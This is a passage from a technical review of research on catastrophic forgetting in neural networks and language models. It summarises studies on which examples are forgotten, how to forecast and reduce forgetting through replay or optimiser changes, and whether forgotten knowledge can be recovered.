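Neither experiment can settle whether forgetting is uniform, because large enough damage reduces recall to zero whether every item lost the same amount or some lost far more than others. The test was also strict. It counted a pattern as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its target, so one bad unit counted as much as total loss. French reports that Hetherington and Seidenberg instead measured how long a network took to relearn the old items. Networks that had failed the strict test often relearned them very quickly, though later work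 found cases where the loss was more severe.

Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, tested forgetting in more modern networks. They used three pairs of tasks: reading handwritten digits with the pixels scrambled in two ways, judging reviews of two kinds of Amazon product, and a mixed pair of reviews and digits. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, gave the best results on both old and new tasks in every pair. The choice of activation function (the formula each unit applies to its input) had no consistent effect, and the same function could be the worst of four under some conditions and the best under others.

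In *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting*, Bell and Lawrence (2021) found that forgetting in two-layer networks depends on the situation. They could predict it well from the gradients of the new task's loss, computed in a single backward pass before the weights are updated.

### Forgetting within one training run

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, followed individual examples while the task stayed the same. They define a forgetting event as a change from a correct to a wrong classification of a training example. Checking every example after every training step would cost too much, so they check an example only when it appears in the current batch:

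1. Before the training step, test whether the network classifies the example correctly.
2. If it was right at the example's previous appearance and is wrong now, add one to that example's count.
3. Store the result, then take the training step.

If the network classifies a photograph wrong, right, right, wrong, right on successive checks, that counts as one forgetting event. The count is a minimum, because the network may forget and relearn an example between checks. Toneva and colleagues call an example unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong again.

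They then retrained networks from scratch without the least-forgotten examples, to see how many they could leave out before accuracy on new images suffered.

| Training set | Unforgettable in all five runs | Could be left out |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 91.7% | 80% |
| Permuted MNIST (digits with the pixels shuffled) | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 31.3% | 30% |

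Some examples were consistently forgotten more often than others. Across ten runs on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds, the forgetting counts from any two runs had an average correlation of 0.892. When Toneva and colleagues added up the counts over two groups of five runs, the totals correlated at 0.976. Replacing the real training steps with random ones, made by shuffling the gradients, caused at most about two forgetting events per example, so chance alone does not explain the higher counts. Largely the same photographs were unforgettable in a much simpler network.

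Such a stable ranking rules out the possibility that all examples are equally likely to be forgotten, at least within a single run. It is still consistent with every example's margin falling by the same amount, because the same small-margin examples would then become misclassified in every run. Toneva and colleagues found that the network tended to misclassify often-forgotten examples by a wider margin, with a rank correlation of −0.74, but an equal drop in margins would produce that pattern too.

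The unforgettable photographs tend to show an obvious, centred object, such as a plane in a clear sky. The photographs with the most forgetting events are more ambiguous, such as a truck against a brown background. To separate the effect of the label from that of the picture, Toneva and colleagues gave 20% of the CIFAR-10 photographs random new labels. These photographs were among the most forgotten, and none was unforgettable. With their original labels, the same photographs had far fewer forgetting events.

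The removal results suggest why some examples resist forgetting. On CIFAR-10, Toneva and colleagues could remove 35% of the photographs, starting with the least forgotten, and lose less than 0.2% in accuracy, whereas removing photographs at random quickly lowered it. The network evidently learns little from the unforgettable photographs that it cannot learn from the others, so each training step on a similar photograph reinforces the unforgettable one. Removing often-forgotten photographs generally lowered accuracy more, except for the most forgotten, some of which may have been mislabeled.

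### Training on one half of the data, then the other

In a single training run, the network soon sees a forgotten example again and can relearn it. After a change of data it no longer sees the example, so the examples with many forgetting events may not be the ones it loses for good. To test this, Toneva and colleagues took 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with no forgetting events and 5,000 with at least one, and trained a network on the two sets in turn, for 20 passes at a time. Accuracy on the forgettable set fell sharply when the network trained on the unforgettable set, but there was little loss in the other direction. The drop on the forgettable set was also larger than in a control experiment with two random sets.

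Unforgettable examples therefore resist forgetting when the training data changes, as well as within a single run. But both sets of photographs came from the same ten classes, so the new ones seldom contradicted the old ones. When a model is trained on helpfulness and harmlessness in sequence, the later examples may often contradict the earlier ones.

In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) studied the order in which a network forgets examples when it is then trained on new data. They split a training set into random halves and trained a network on one half until it classified every example correctly. They then trained it on the other half and recorded, for each old example, the epoch (a full pass through the data) after which the network never classified it correctly again. They call this the second-split forgetting time. For comparison,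 they also recorded how long the network had taken to learn each example.

With 10% of the CIFAR-10 labels changed at random, the network forgot the mislabelled photographs much faster than the correctly labelled ones, even though it had often learned the mislabelled ones at least as early. A large share of the correctly labelled photographs were never forgotten.

How hard an example was to learn had little effect on whether it was forgotten. When Maini and colleagues trained a network on digits and photographs together, it learned the photographs more slowly but was not much more likely to forget them.

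The evidence on rare examples is weaker. In artificial data, the network forgot examples from rare groups slowly, well after the mislabelled ones. To test rarity on photographs, Maini and colleagues built classes from subgroups of 32 to 500 images. The network took longer to learn smaller subgroups, but subgroup size had very little correlation with how long it took to forget them.

The first-order rule from the previous section explains the order in the artificial data. A mislabelled cat looks like the many correctly labelled cats in the new half, and training on each of them pushes the network's answer away from the wrong label. An example from a rare group has almost nothing in common with the new data, so its inner product with the new examples is close to zero and the network's answer to it drifts only through accumulated noise. For a common but difficult group, the new half contains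 similar examples, and training on them reinforces the right answer. Maini and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with more weights than examples. If training on the new half continues forever, the model's answer to the rare example ends up close to chance.

When a network forgets a wrong label, its score on the old training labels falls but its answers get closer to the truth. Removing the fastest-forgotten examples from noisy training data made a newly trained network more accurate. Fast forgetting can also reveal that a network learned a shortcut. A network trained to tell horses from aeroplanes soon forgot the planes on green backgrounds and the horses on blue ones, which suggests that it had been relying on the background.

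Forgetting events within one run are poor at identifying mislabelled examples. The table gives each measure's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled example as more suspect than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Training set | Second-split forgetting time | Time to learn | Number of forgetting events |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.740 | 0.580 |
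| CIFAR-100 | 0.865 | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| Imagenette (photographs) | 0.931 | 0.834 | 0.781 |
| MNIST | 0.997 | 0.973 | 0.377 |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.386 |

This seems to contradict Toneva and colleagues, who found many forgetting events among mislabelled photographs. Maini and colleagues suggest that a network often learns a mislabelled example so late that it has little time left to forget it. Differences in method may also contribute. Toneva and colleagues trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, while Maini and colleagues stopped after at most 100, or sooner if the network had fitted all its training data. Second-split forgetting time is also not always the best detector. On CIFAR-100, counting the epochs in which the network classified an example correctly during the first half scored 0.899.

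In one experiment, Maini and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, again training on one half of the data and then the other. They list ten sentences that the model had forgotten by the third epoch on the second half, all of which were mislabeled in the original dataset. For instance, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly" was labeled negative.

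The forgetting times correlated at 0.81 between random seeds, so here too some examples were consistently more at risk than others. But the times depended heavily on the learning rate in the second half. A large network can learn the new data without forgetting any of the old if the rate is very low, and can forget catastrophically if it is very high. It forgets some examples before others only at rates between those extremes.

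### Layers and similar tasks

Forgetting is also uneven across the network's layers. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. They compared each layer's activity before and after training on the second task. Activity changed a great deal in layers near the output but hardly at all in layers near the input.

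To test whether those changes caused the forgetting, the researchers reset blocks of layers to their weights from the end of training on the old task. Resetting the layers nearest the output, apart from the output layer itself, restored much more of the accuracy on the old task than resetting the same number of layers near the input. The pattern held for three network designs. Replay and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that matter for the old task, both reduced forgetting mainly by keeping the later layers stable.

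Similarity between tasks reduced forgetting in some experiments and increased it in others, which was puzzling at first. A network that had learned to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it was then trained on another pair of objects than on a pair of animals. But when a network had learned two animals and two objects together, training on new objects made it forget the old objects more than the old animals.

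Ramasesh and colleagues explain both results by what the network had learned to distinguish. A network trained only on objects has not learned to represent animals differently, so training it on animals changes features that the old task uses. Once a network has learned to separate animals from objects, training on one interferes less with the other. To test this, they added a third category of miscellaneous images to the old task, which trained the network to represent unfamiliar images differently, and forgetting decreased. They also varied how similar the tasks were by blending old and new images in different proportions. Forgetting was worst at intermediate blends, as predicted by the theory that moderately similar tasks interfere most.

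How similar two tasks are therefore depends partly on the network's earlier training, and nobody can read it off the datasets alone.

Ramasesh and colleagues varied the number of weights by roughly a factor of ten and found that wider networks did better on each task but forgot about as much. They trained all of these networks from scratch, however, whereas a language model has already had broad pretraining when fine-tuning starts. French describes experiments in which McRae and Hetherington eliminated catastrophic interference by first training a network on random samples from a highly regular domain. New items from that domain then resembled what the network had already learned, so they did little damage. This suggests that a pretrained language model would forget less severely than the network that lost its sums, at least when the new data follows patterns the model has already learned.

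## Experiments on language models that follow each old example through fine-tuning

Two early studies of forgetting in language models measured averages. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text or composing a headline, and tested their general abilities along the way. Larger models lost more of these abilities. Averaged over the five stages, a BLOOMZ model with 1.1 billion parameters lost 9.5% of its starting accuracy on MMLU, while one with 7.1 billion lost 18.4%. Luo and colleagues suggest that the larger models lost more because they had greater ability to begin with. The MMLU scores fit this explanation, since both models ended near the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The small model fell from 27.2% to 23.8% and the large one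 from 33.1% to 25.6%.

Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, used LoRA to train Llama 2 7B Chat on news articles and, separately, on instruction data. He measured how far the model's predictions on Wikipedia text moved from the original model's. This distance rose almost linearly as the loss on the new data fell, and the number of trained weights made little difference to this relationship. He concluded that neither stopping early nor training fewer weights can avoid forgetting at a given level of new learning. But his measure counts every change from the original predictions as forgetting, including corrections.

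Kalajdzievski's results also show that average accuracy can change little while many individual answers change. After 200 training steps on instruction data, the model's accuracy on a set of hard multiple-choice questions fell from 54.1% to 52.0%, but it gave the same answer as before on only 67.2% of them. Some of the changed answers went from one wrong option to another, so the model could have lost the right answer on as few as 2.1% of the questions or as many as 17%.

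Later measurements don't show a consistent relationship between model size and forgetting. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, fine-tuned several model families and measured the increase in loss per token on old text. The increase was 0.026 for OLMo-1B and 0.080 for OLMo-7B, but 0.0045 for OLMo2-7B and 0.0038 for OLMo2-13B. In the Pythia family, the 3-billion-parameter model forgot much less than the 1-billion and 6.9-billion ones. When Han, Song and Park (2026) trained Pythia models on Korean in *A Deafening Silence*, forgetting fell from 0.66 at 410 million parameters to 0.10 at 12 billion, the opposite of the trend Luo and colleagues found. However, all the models trained on the same 40 million tokens, so the larger ones had far less new data per parameter, and the two largest also used a lower learning rate.

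### Forecasting which answers an update will break

Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, studied what a model forgets when it is trained to correct a single mistake. They used BART0 (400 million parameters) and two FLAN-T5 models (780 million and 3 billion). For each question a model got wrong, they usually trained the original model on that question alone for 30 steps. They then retested it on 3,600 examples from 36 tasks in its earlier training and recorded which right answers had become wrong. The model typically forgot 1% to 10% of the old examples.

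The losses were often hard to explain from the text. For example, FLAN-T5 had correctly judged that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were duplicates, but it reversed that judgment after being fine-tuned to correct its answer to an unrelated question about research methods.

The model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next words, explain this. Training on the research question lowered the score of "duplicates" by 3.78 and that of "not" by 3.38. This did not matter for that question, because neither word was a plausible answer. But part of the change carried over to the weight-loss question, where "duplicates" fell by 0.40 and "not" by 0.26. "Duplicates" had been ahead of "not" by only 0.07, so it ended up 0.07 behind.

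Jin and Ren built several models to forecast such losses without retesting every old example. The simplest ignores the new question and counts how often earlier corrections made each old answer wrong. If the count exceeds a threshold, it predicts that the next correction will make that answer wrong too.

Another approach predicts forgetting from changes in the logits. It multiplies the logit changes on the corrected question by that question's similarity to the old example, adds the result to the old example's logits, and checks whether the top answer changes. One version computes the similarity from the language model's final layer, and another trains a separate network to estimate it. The last approach uses no logits and instead trains a network to encode each example as a short vector, then predicts forgetting from the inner product of two vectors. Jin and Ren also give this model each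 old example's past forgetting rate, so the inner product only has to account for what that rate doesn't explain.

They scored the forecasts by F1, which combines the share of predicted losses that happened with the share of actual losses that the forecaster predicted. A perfect forecast scores 100. If 10% of old answers are lost, a forecaster that ignores the examples can score at most about 18, by predicting that every answer will be lost.

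| Forecast based on | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5 780M, all weights trained | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past forgetting only | 55.8 | 48.4 | 41.4 |
| Logits, with similarity from the model's final layer | 43.3 | 12.7 | 17.5 |
| Logits, with learned similarity | 57.2 | 40.9 | 31.4 |
| Learned similarity and past forgetting | 67.2 | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Past forgetting alone predicted later forgetting well. For the FLAN-T5 models, adding information about the new question improved the predictions by only two or three points. The predictive power of past forgetting is strong evidence against the version of uniform degradation in which every old example is equally likely to be forgotten.

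Adding the learned similarity between examples helped more for BART0, but much of that gain disappeared when Jin and Ren tested the forecasts on held-out tasks. On those tasks, past forgetting alone scored 46, the learned similarity alone scored 35, and the two combined scored about 50. A record of which old answers are easily forgotten therefore transferred to new tasks better than the learned similarity did.

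The logit forecast based on the model's final layer is a version of the first-order rule from the theory section. It worked well when Jin and Ren trained only the output layer, where similarity in the final layer gives the gradient inner products exactly. It scored 70 on BART0 and 68 on the smaller FLAN-T5. When the other layers could also change, it did worse than counting how often each example had been forgotten before.

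Like the forgetting counts for image classifiers, these results don't rule out that fine-tuning reduces every answer's margin by the same amount, since answers with small margins would still be forgotten most often. The weight-loss question had a small margin. Researchers need a continuous measure of damage to distinguish an answer that started with a small margin from one that lost more than others.

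### Replaying the answers at risk

Jin and Ren also used the forecasts to choose which old examples to replay. They corrected a series of mistakes one after another, replayed a few old examples every five or ten training steps, and compared different ways of choosing them. The table gives the percentage fall in the number of old examples the model answered correctly.

| Replayed examples | BART0, all weights trained | FLAN-T5 780M, LoRA | FLAN-T5 3B, LoRA |
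|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.27% | 5.46% | 4.38% |
| Random | 5.77% | 3.27% | 1.91% |
| Often forgotten before | 4.65% | 1.49% | 1.20% |
| Predicted by learned similarity and past forgetting | 1.63% | 0.30% | 0.14% |
| Actually forgotten | 0.90% | 0.19% | 0.03% |

Targeted replay removed most of the forgetting that remained with random replay, using the same number of replayed examples. The last row is an upper bound, since its method is impractical: it requires retesting all the old examples after every correction. Replay did not make the corrections less successful. However, the models replayed examples from the same pool that Jin and Ren used to measure forgetting, which favours a method that correctly picks the examples that would be forgotten. The trends were the same on a separate validation set.

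### A matrix of new tasks and old examples

In their study of low-rank associations, Jin and Ren moved from single corrections to whole tasks. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on each of 85 tasks, starting from the original model every time, and measured the effect on 141,876 passages from its pretraining data. Each entry in the resulting matrix is the increase in loss per token on one old passage after training on one new task. This loss, which they call log perplexity, is the negative average log-probability per token. They built similar matrices for other models, including an instruction-tuned OLMo.

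A small invented matrix shows how they analysed these 12 million numbers:

| New task | Old passage A | Old passage B | Old passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Task 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Task 3 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

In the first two rows, each entry is the task's strength multiplied by the passage's fragility, where the tasks have strengths of 1 and 2 and passages A, B and C have fragilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04. A matrix whose entries all follow this pattern has rank one. Some tasks then do more damage than others, but every task damages passage C most and passage A least.

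Task 3 doesn't fit this pattern. With a strength of 3, it would have produced 0.03, 0.06 and 0.12. Matching the real row requires a second pattern that adds 0.05 to A, nothing to B and −0.07 to C, so the rank is two. Each further rank can describe another group of passages that certain tasks damage more or less than the passages' general fragility would suggest.

In the OLMo matrices, one pattern accounted for more than half of the variation, and three together accounted for at least 69%. The later patterns were only partly interpretable. For OLMo-7B, one of them distinguished passages taken from the programming site Stack Overflow from other text. Fine-tuning on summarisation caused less forgetting of these passages than of other text, while fine-tuning on certain paraphrasing tasks caused more.

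Similarity between the old and new text explained little of the forgetting. Across several measures of textual similarity, the correlation never reached 0.25. Inner products between gradients, taken before fine-tuning, were even weaker predictors, with correlations of 0.06 for OLMo-1B and 0.01 for OLMo-7B. The forgetting caused by two different tasks correlated more strongly, at 0.58 on average for OLMo-1B and 0.40 for OLMo-7B. The damage done by other tasks is therefore a better guide than textual similarity to which passages a new task will damage.

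### Testing the versions of uniform degradation

The correlations between tasks are better evidence than the good rank-one fit that some passages are more fragile than others. The matrix would also have rank one if each task raised the loss on every passage by the same amount, because all the columns would be identical. But in that case, the only differences between passages would be noise, and noise from separate training runs should not correlate at 0.40 or 0.58.

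The pattern also changed little when Jin and Ren repeated the training of OLMo-7B on eight tasks with a different random seed. Forgetting in the two sets of runs correlated at 0.94. When they replayed random old examples during training, forgetting still correlated with the original runs at 0.79, although none of the tested passages had been replayed.

On this scale, equal shrinkage would mean that a task raises every passage's loss by the same percentage. Passages with a high starting loss would then have the largest increases after every task, and the damage from any two tasks would be almost perfectly correlated. The correlations between tasks were far lower than the correlation between seeds, so noise is unlikely to explain why they were low. The reversal for Stack Overflow passages also contradicts equal shrinkage, which would keep the order of damage the same.

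These results refute both rules for the loss per token, which is a different measure from the margin. If the same new task improved some old examples and harmed others, that would count against both rules on any scale. About half of all entries in the matrix for the instruction-tuned OLMo were improvements, but that count pools all the new tasks. Some tasks may have helped nearly every old example while others harmed nearly every one.

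The simple structure appeared in every model family Jin and Ren tested, though less clearly in the more capable ones. With 19 new tasks, three patterns explained over 88% of the variation in Pythia and MPT, about 75% in OLMo-7B and about 65% in OLMo2. Jin and Ren suggest that a model with broader knowledge has something different in common with each new task. In a small experiment with rotated digits, forgetting was indeed harder to reduce to one pattern when the new rotations came from the range the network already knew. Noise may also contribute, because OLMo2 forgot so little that random variation could make up a larger share of its matrix. Jin and Ren tested each family on its own pretraining data, so the similar structure doesn't show that the same texts are fragile in every model.

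Raising OLMo-7B's learning rate from 2×10⁻⁶ to 5×10⁻⁶ increased forgetting on all passages and made the forgetting simpler to describe, with three patterns explaining 96% of its variation instead of 75%. LoRA caused less forgetting, but three patterns still explained 93% of the variation.

Forgetting also depended on what the model learned. Jin and Ren trained the instruction-tuned OLMo on responses from UltraFeedback, a collection of ranked answers, using supervised fine-tuning on single responses rather than DPO on pairs. Training on preferred responses slightly lowered the average loss on the model's old instruction data, while training on rejected responses raised it. The damage from rejected responses still correlated at 0.65 with the examples' average fragility across other tasks, so even data that contradicted the earlier training mostly harmed the examples that other tasks tended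 to harm.

### Predicting the effect of an unseen task

If a few patterns describe the matrix, a researcher can measure a few entries for a new task and calculate the rest. This is called matrix completion, and film services use it to predict a customer's ratings from a few known ones. Suppose a fourth task in the invented matrix raises the loss on passages A and B by 0.10 each. The second pattern does not affect B, so the task's strength on the first pattern must be 0.10 / 0.02 = 5. The first pattern then accounts for 0.05 of the increase for A. The second pattern must account for the other 0.05, so its strength is 1. The predicted increase for C is therefore 5 × 0.04 − 0.07 = 0.13. With only the first pattern and the measurement of A, the prediction would have been 0.40.

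Jin and Ren measured 30 random old examples after fine-tuning on each new task and used five patterns to predict all the others. On the instruction-tuned OLMo, their predictions of which answers would become wrong had an F1 of 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing. A simpler model, which adds one number for the task to one number for the example, reached 55.8. When the new tasks were of a different kind from those in the matrix, the simpler model had a slightly higher F1 (43.6 compared with 42.9). For predicted increases in loss, the five patterns reduced the typical error by 22% on MPT, but by less than 4% on both OLMo base models.

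Most of the forgetting that researchers can predict in these OLMo models therefore depends on how much forgetting the new task causes overall and how easily each example is forgotten. Particular tasks also interact with particular examples, but these interactions are harder to predict.

Jin and Ren then used the predictions to choose examples for replay. A passage was 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one whose predicted increase in loss was 0.1 lower. In most set-ups, this targeted replay reduced forgetting of old passages that the model never replayed significantly more than random replay did. The benefit did not clearly extend to ordinary benchmarks. After OLMo-7B learned a set of instruction tasks, its average score on SciQ, a test of science questions, fell from 88.6% to 84.1% without replay, 84.8% with random replay and 85.1% with targeted replay. The instruction-tuned OLMo fell from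 39.9% to about 21% on a test of following instructions, whichever method Jin and Ren used.

The gain is much smaller than in the experiments on single corrections, probably partly because the test passages were separate from the replayed ones. Jin and Ren also trained on each task from the same starting model, so their matrix cannot show how training on one task changes what the model forgets when it is trained on the next.

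### Forgetting through words that the new data lacks

Han and colleagues looked for the weights responsible for forgetting. They trained models on Korean text without replay and measured the increase in loss on English and code. They then repeated the training with one group of weights frozen and measured how much forgetting remained. They ran this test on six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

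The most useful weights to freeze were in the output embeddings, the vectors that turn the model's internal state into a score for each token. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest recent gradients removed 31% to 51% of forgetting in five of the six models, and the models learned Korean just as well. These weights belong largely to tokens that are rare or absent in the new data. Freezing an equal number of weights in the model's inner layers removed at most 12%. The sixth model, Pythia-160M, collapsed at its chosen learning rate but showed the same pattern at a lower one.

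The output embeddings are the part of the model that researchers can protect without slowing down new learning, but the phrase "lives in" in the paper's subtitle is too strong a description of their role in forgetting. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, freezing inner-layer weights with larger gradients removed 57% of forgetting, along with 13.5% of the new learning. The shares of forgetting linked to different parts of a network overlap because a change in one part affects others.

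Because of the softmax, training at each position in the Korean text raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others. An English word that never appears in the text gets only a downward push. Each push is tiny because the model already gives the word a very low probability there, but the pushes point in similar directions and add up.

Adam then makes them much larger. It divides each weight's average recent gradient by a measure of that gradient's typical size, √v, plus a small constant ε. If the gradient is steady, the two sizes nearly cancel, and even a minute gradient produces almost a full step. Han and colleagues raised ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ for the output embeddings alone. The table shows the effect on two weights with steady gradients, as a share of a full step:

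| Output weight | Size of gradient | Step with ε = 10⁻⁸ | Step with ε = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent token | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 83% | 0.05% |
| Frequent token | 10⁻⁴ | Almost 100% | 50% |

The change almost stops the drift of absent tokens while frequent ones can still learn. Han and colleagues tested it on eight models from four families:

| Model | Forgetting with usual ε | Forgetting with higher ε | Reduction |
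|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (lower learning rate) | 1.448 | 0.388 | 73.2% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.664 | 0.373 | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.629 | 0.202 | 67.9% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.361 | 0.187 | 48.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.473 | 0.261 | 44.8% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 1.137 | 0.689 | 39.4% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.109 | 0.044 | 60.2% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.101 | 0.035 | 65.3% |

In every model except Pythia-160M, the change removed between 39.4% and 67.9% of forgetting, and none of these models learned less Korean on average. But the result for Pythia-410M depends on the seeds. The table averages three runs, and with six, the reduction was only 32.7%, below the range Han and colleagues report, and the model learned 7% less Korean. The method also stopped working well at high learning rates, and it applies only to optimisers that rescale each weight's step separately, as Adam does.

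Han and colleagues can estimate the risk of forgetting before training by counting the tokens in the old text that are rare in the new text. For Pythia, 34% of positions in the old text held a token that was rare in the new mathematical text, compared with 56% for code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting increased in the same order, though partly because the Korean runs used a higher learning rate. The count ranked new datasets correctly for a given model but was a poor predictor of which models would forget more.

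In three models trained on Korean, a single shared direction accounted for 66% to 81% of the movement, measured by squared distance, of the vectors for tokens absent from the new data. For frequent tokens, it accounted for at most 13%. A shift common to all absent tokens lowers them relative to tokens that the new data uses, but barely changes their order among themselves. This kind of forgetting is therefore selective, but roughly uniform among the absent tokens. Han and colleagues measured average loss on old text, so they did not directly test whether the damage falls on predictions of absent tokens, as this mechanism implies.

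The mechanism matters much less when the old and new data use the same words. In English instruction tuning on the Alpaca dataset, the higher ε removed only 6% to 15% of forgetting in three models, compared with 30% to 43% on a Korean counterpart. Most of the forgetting on Alpaca came from the inner layers, where old abilities and new learning share weights. Training an English-speaking model first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness is closer to the Alpaca case. LoRA usually leaves the output embeddings frozen, which protects them from this drift. When Han and colleagues unfroze the embeddings while training Qwen with LoRA, forgetting rose from 0.12 to 2.82.

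Subtracting part of the shared drift from the absent tokens' vectors after training reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, and subtracting all of it damaged the new learning. Removing only the movement that was not shared made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times as large. Han and colleagues infer that this unshared movement had been compensating for the drift, so the model's old abilities had come to depend on vectors that training had already moved.

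## Tests of whether forgotten knowledge is erased or only out of reach

A model that stops giving an old answer may have lost the information or may only be failing to produce it. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by accuracy or by chance-corrected counts of lost items, so they use recovery tests. They change something that could not have supplied the answer, such as the wording of the prompt, and if the answer comes back, they conclude that the model still held the information.

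If a method restores a forgotten answer, that is evidence the knowledge survived only when the method did not supply the information. A new prompt does not change the weights, so a restored answer must come from them unless the prompt reveals it or makes it easier to guess. A few training steps on old data could reteach the answer, so researchers need to test old items left out of the retraining or compare the model with one that never learned the material. They can also remove part of the fine-tuning update, but removing all of it would bring back the original model. Partial removal is useful evidence only if it restores more old answers than stopping fine-tuning earlier would, for the same amount of new learning.

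A failed recovery test proves much less, because another prompt or edit might have worked.

### Prompts, brief retraining and repair

Two earlier studies established that some forgetting in language models is reversible. As Palit and colleagues summarise them, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) found that a different prompt can restore lost abilities, and Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) reversed forgetting by briefly training on a few old examples. Kotha and colleagues explain their result in terms of task inference, which is how the model works out its task from the prompt. Zheng and colleagues, who worked with invented biographies, coined the term "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of task alignment rather than of knowledge.

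A large recovery does not always show that the knowledge was still stored. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attaches a small network to a fine-tuned model to correct its internal state just before it produces an answer. With this network and no further training, models fine-tuned on three specialised tasks reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their specialised performance. But the system that generates the added networks was trained on other fine-tuned models, using general questions with correct answers, so some of the restored performance may be new learning.

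Whether a model appears to have forgotten something can depend on the question format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. A loss of 3.0 percentage points on commonsense questions appeared in all 12 fine-tuned models they compared, and looked like ordinary forgetting. The prompts had asked for reasoning followed by an answer on a separate line. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the originals.

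On 300 questions, that is a change from about nine questions behind to five ahead. Both gaps are small compared with the noise in training. Three runs that differed only in the random seed had overall scores up to 7.7 points apart. The agreement among 12 models is therefore better evidence than the size of either gap.

At least one loss in the study remains after accounting for answer format. A later fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen model scored 75.8% on a larger commonsense test, compared with 82.4% for the original, and omitted the requested final line in about 23% of its answers. Among answers that included the line, the fine-tuned version scored 78.8% and the original 82.8%, a gap of 4 points. In mathematics, counting only answers with the line reduced the gap from 9.6 points to 0.2. These comparisons may be biased, because the model may omit the line more often on harder questions.

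The study also includes a case where a prompt failed to elicit an ability the model still had. Kirouane and Petrocheilos prompted an earlier fine-tuned Qwen model to reason in English on 1,000 Greek questions, and it never did, although it reasoned in English on 99.3% of English questions. Fine-tuning had tied the language of its reasoning to the language of the question, and the prompt could not override that.

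### Old facts that return without replay

In the experiment described in the first section, Palit and colleagues found that further training on new facts brought back old ones that the same training had hidden, without a new prompt or old data.

They had pretrained a Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on two groups of 2,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves, using the first half for group A and the second for group B. They then trained the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

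The model's recall of facts about group A fell as low as 12%. But at that point, when the researchers compared only answers from group A's half, the correct one still ranked first for 86% of the facts. Answers from the other half now ranked above the old answers, but the order of the old answers among themselves had barely changed.

For example, suppose the model gives the right city a score of 8, another city in the same half 5, and the best city in the other half 4. Fine-tuning lowers every score in the right city's half by 3 and raises every score in the other half by 3. The right city now has 5, which is 2 points below the best city in the other half but still 3 points above the other city in its own half.

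To explain why so many facts move together, Palit and colleagues built a small associative memory, a network that stores pairs of a subject and an answer. It represents each subject by a vector called a key:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The part μ is the same for every fact, e_i is random and specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. Questions about the same attribute similarly share structure in the Transformer. The memory multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get an internal state, rescales that state to a fixed length, and uses a second matrix to score the possible answers.

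A training step on a new fact moves an old fact's state in proportion to the overlap between their keys, as in the first-order rule. The random parts of the keys are nearly perpendicular when the vectors are long, so any two keys overlap by about α. All old states therefore move at approximately the same rate:

$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

Here h_old is the model's internal state for an old fact, and δ̄_new is the average error signal from the new facts. Because all the new answers are in one half, their errors all push probability toward that half. The errors also push toward different answers within it, and those parts of the signal largely cancel. If the new answers come from both halves, the common push largely cancels too, and only gradual forgetting remains.

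### Why the collapse reverses

The reversal depends on normalisation, a rescaling step that Transformers also use. Suppose the part of a state that identifies one fact has length 1, and the common shift adds a perpendicular part of length 3. The combined length is √10, so rescaling the state to length 1 shrinks the identifying part from 1 to about 0.32.

This initially helps with the new facts, because their identifying parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned these facts individually, the same parts point to the right answers and making them fainter becomes harmful. Training then reduces the shift. If s is the size of the shift and σ the length of the identifying part, the rate of change has the same sign as the right-hand side of

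$$\frac{ds}{dt}\propto \sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{individual}}$$

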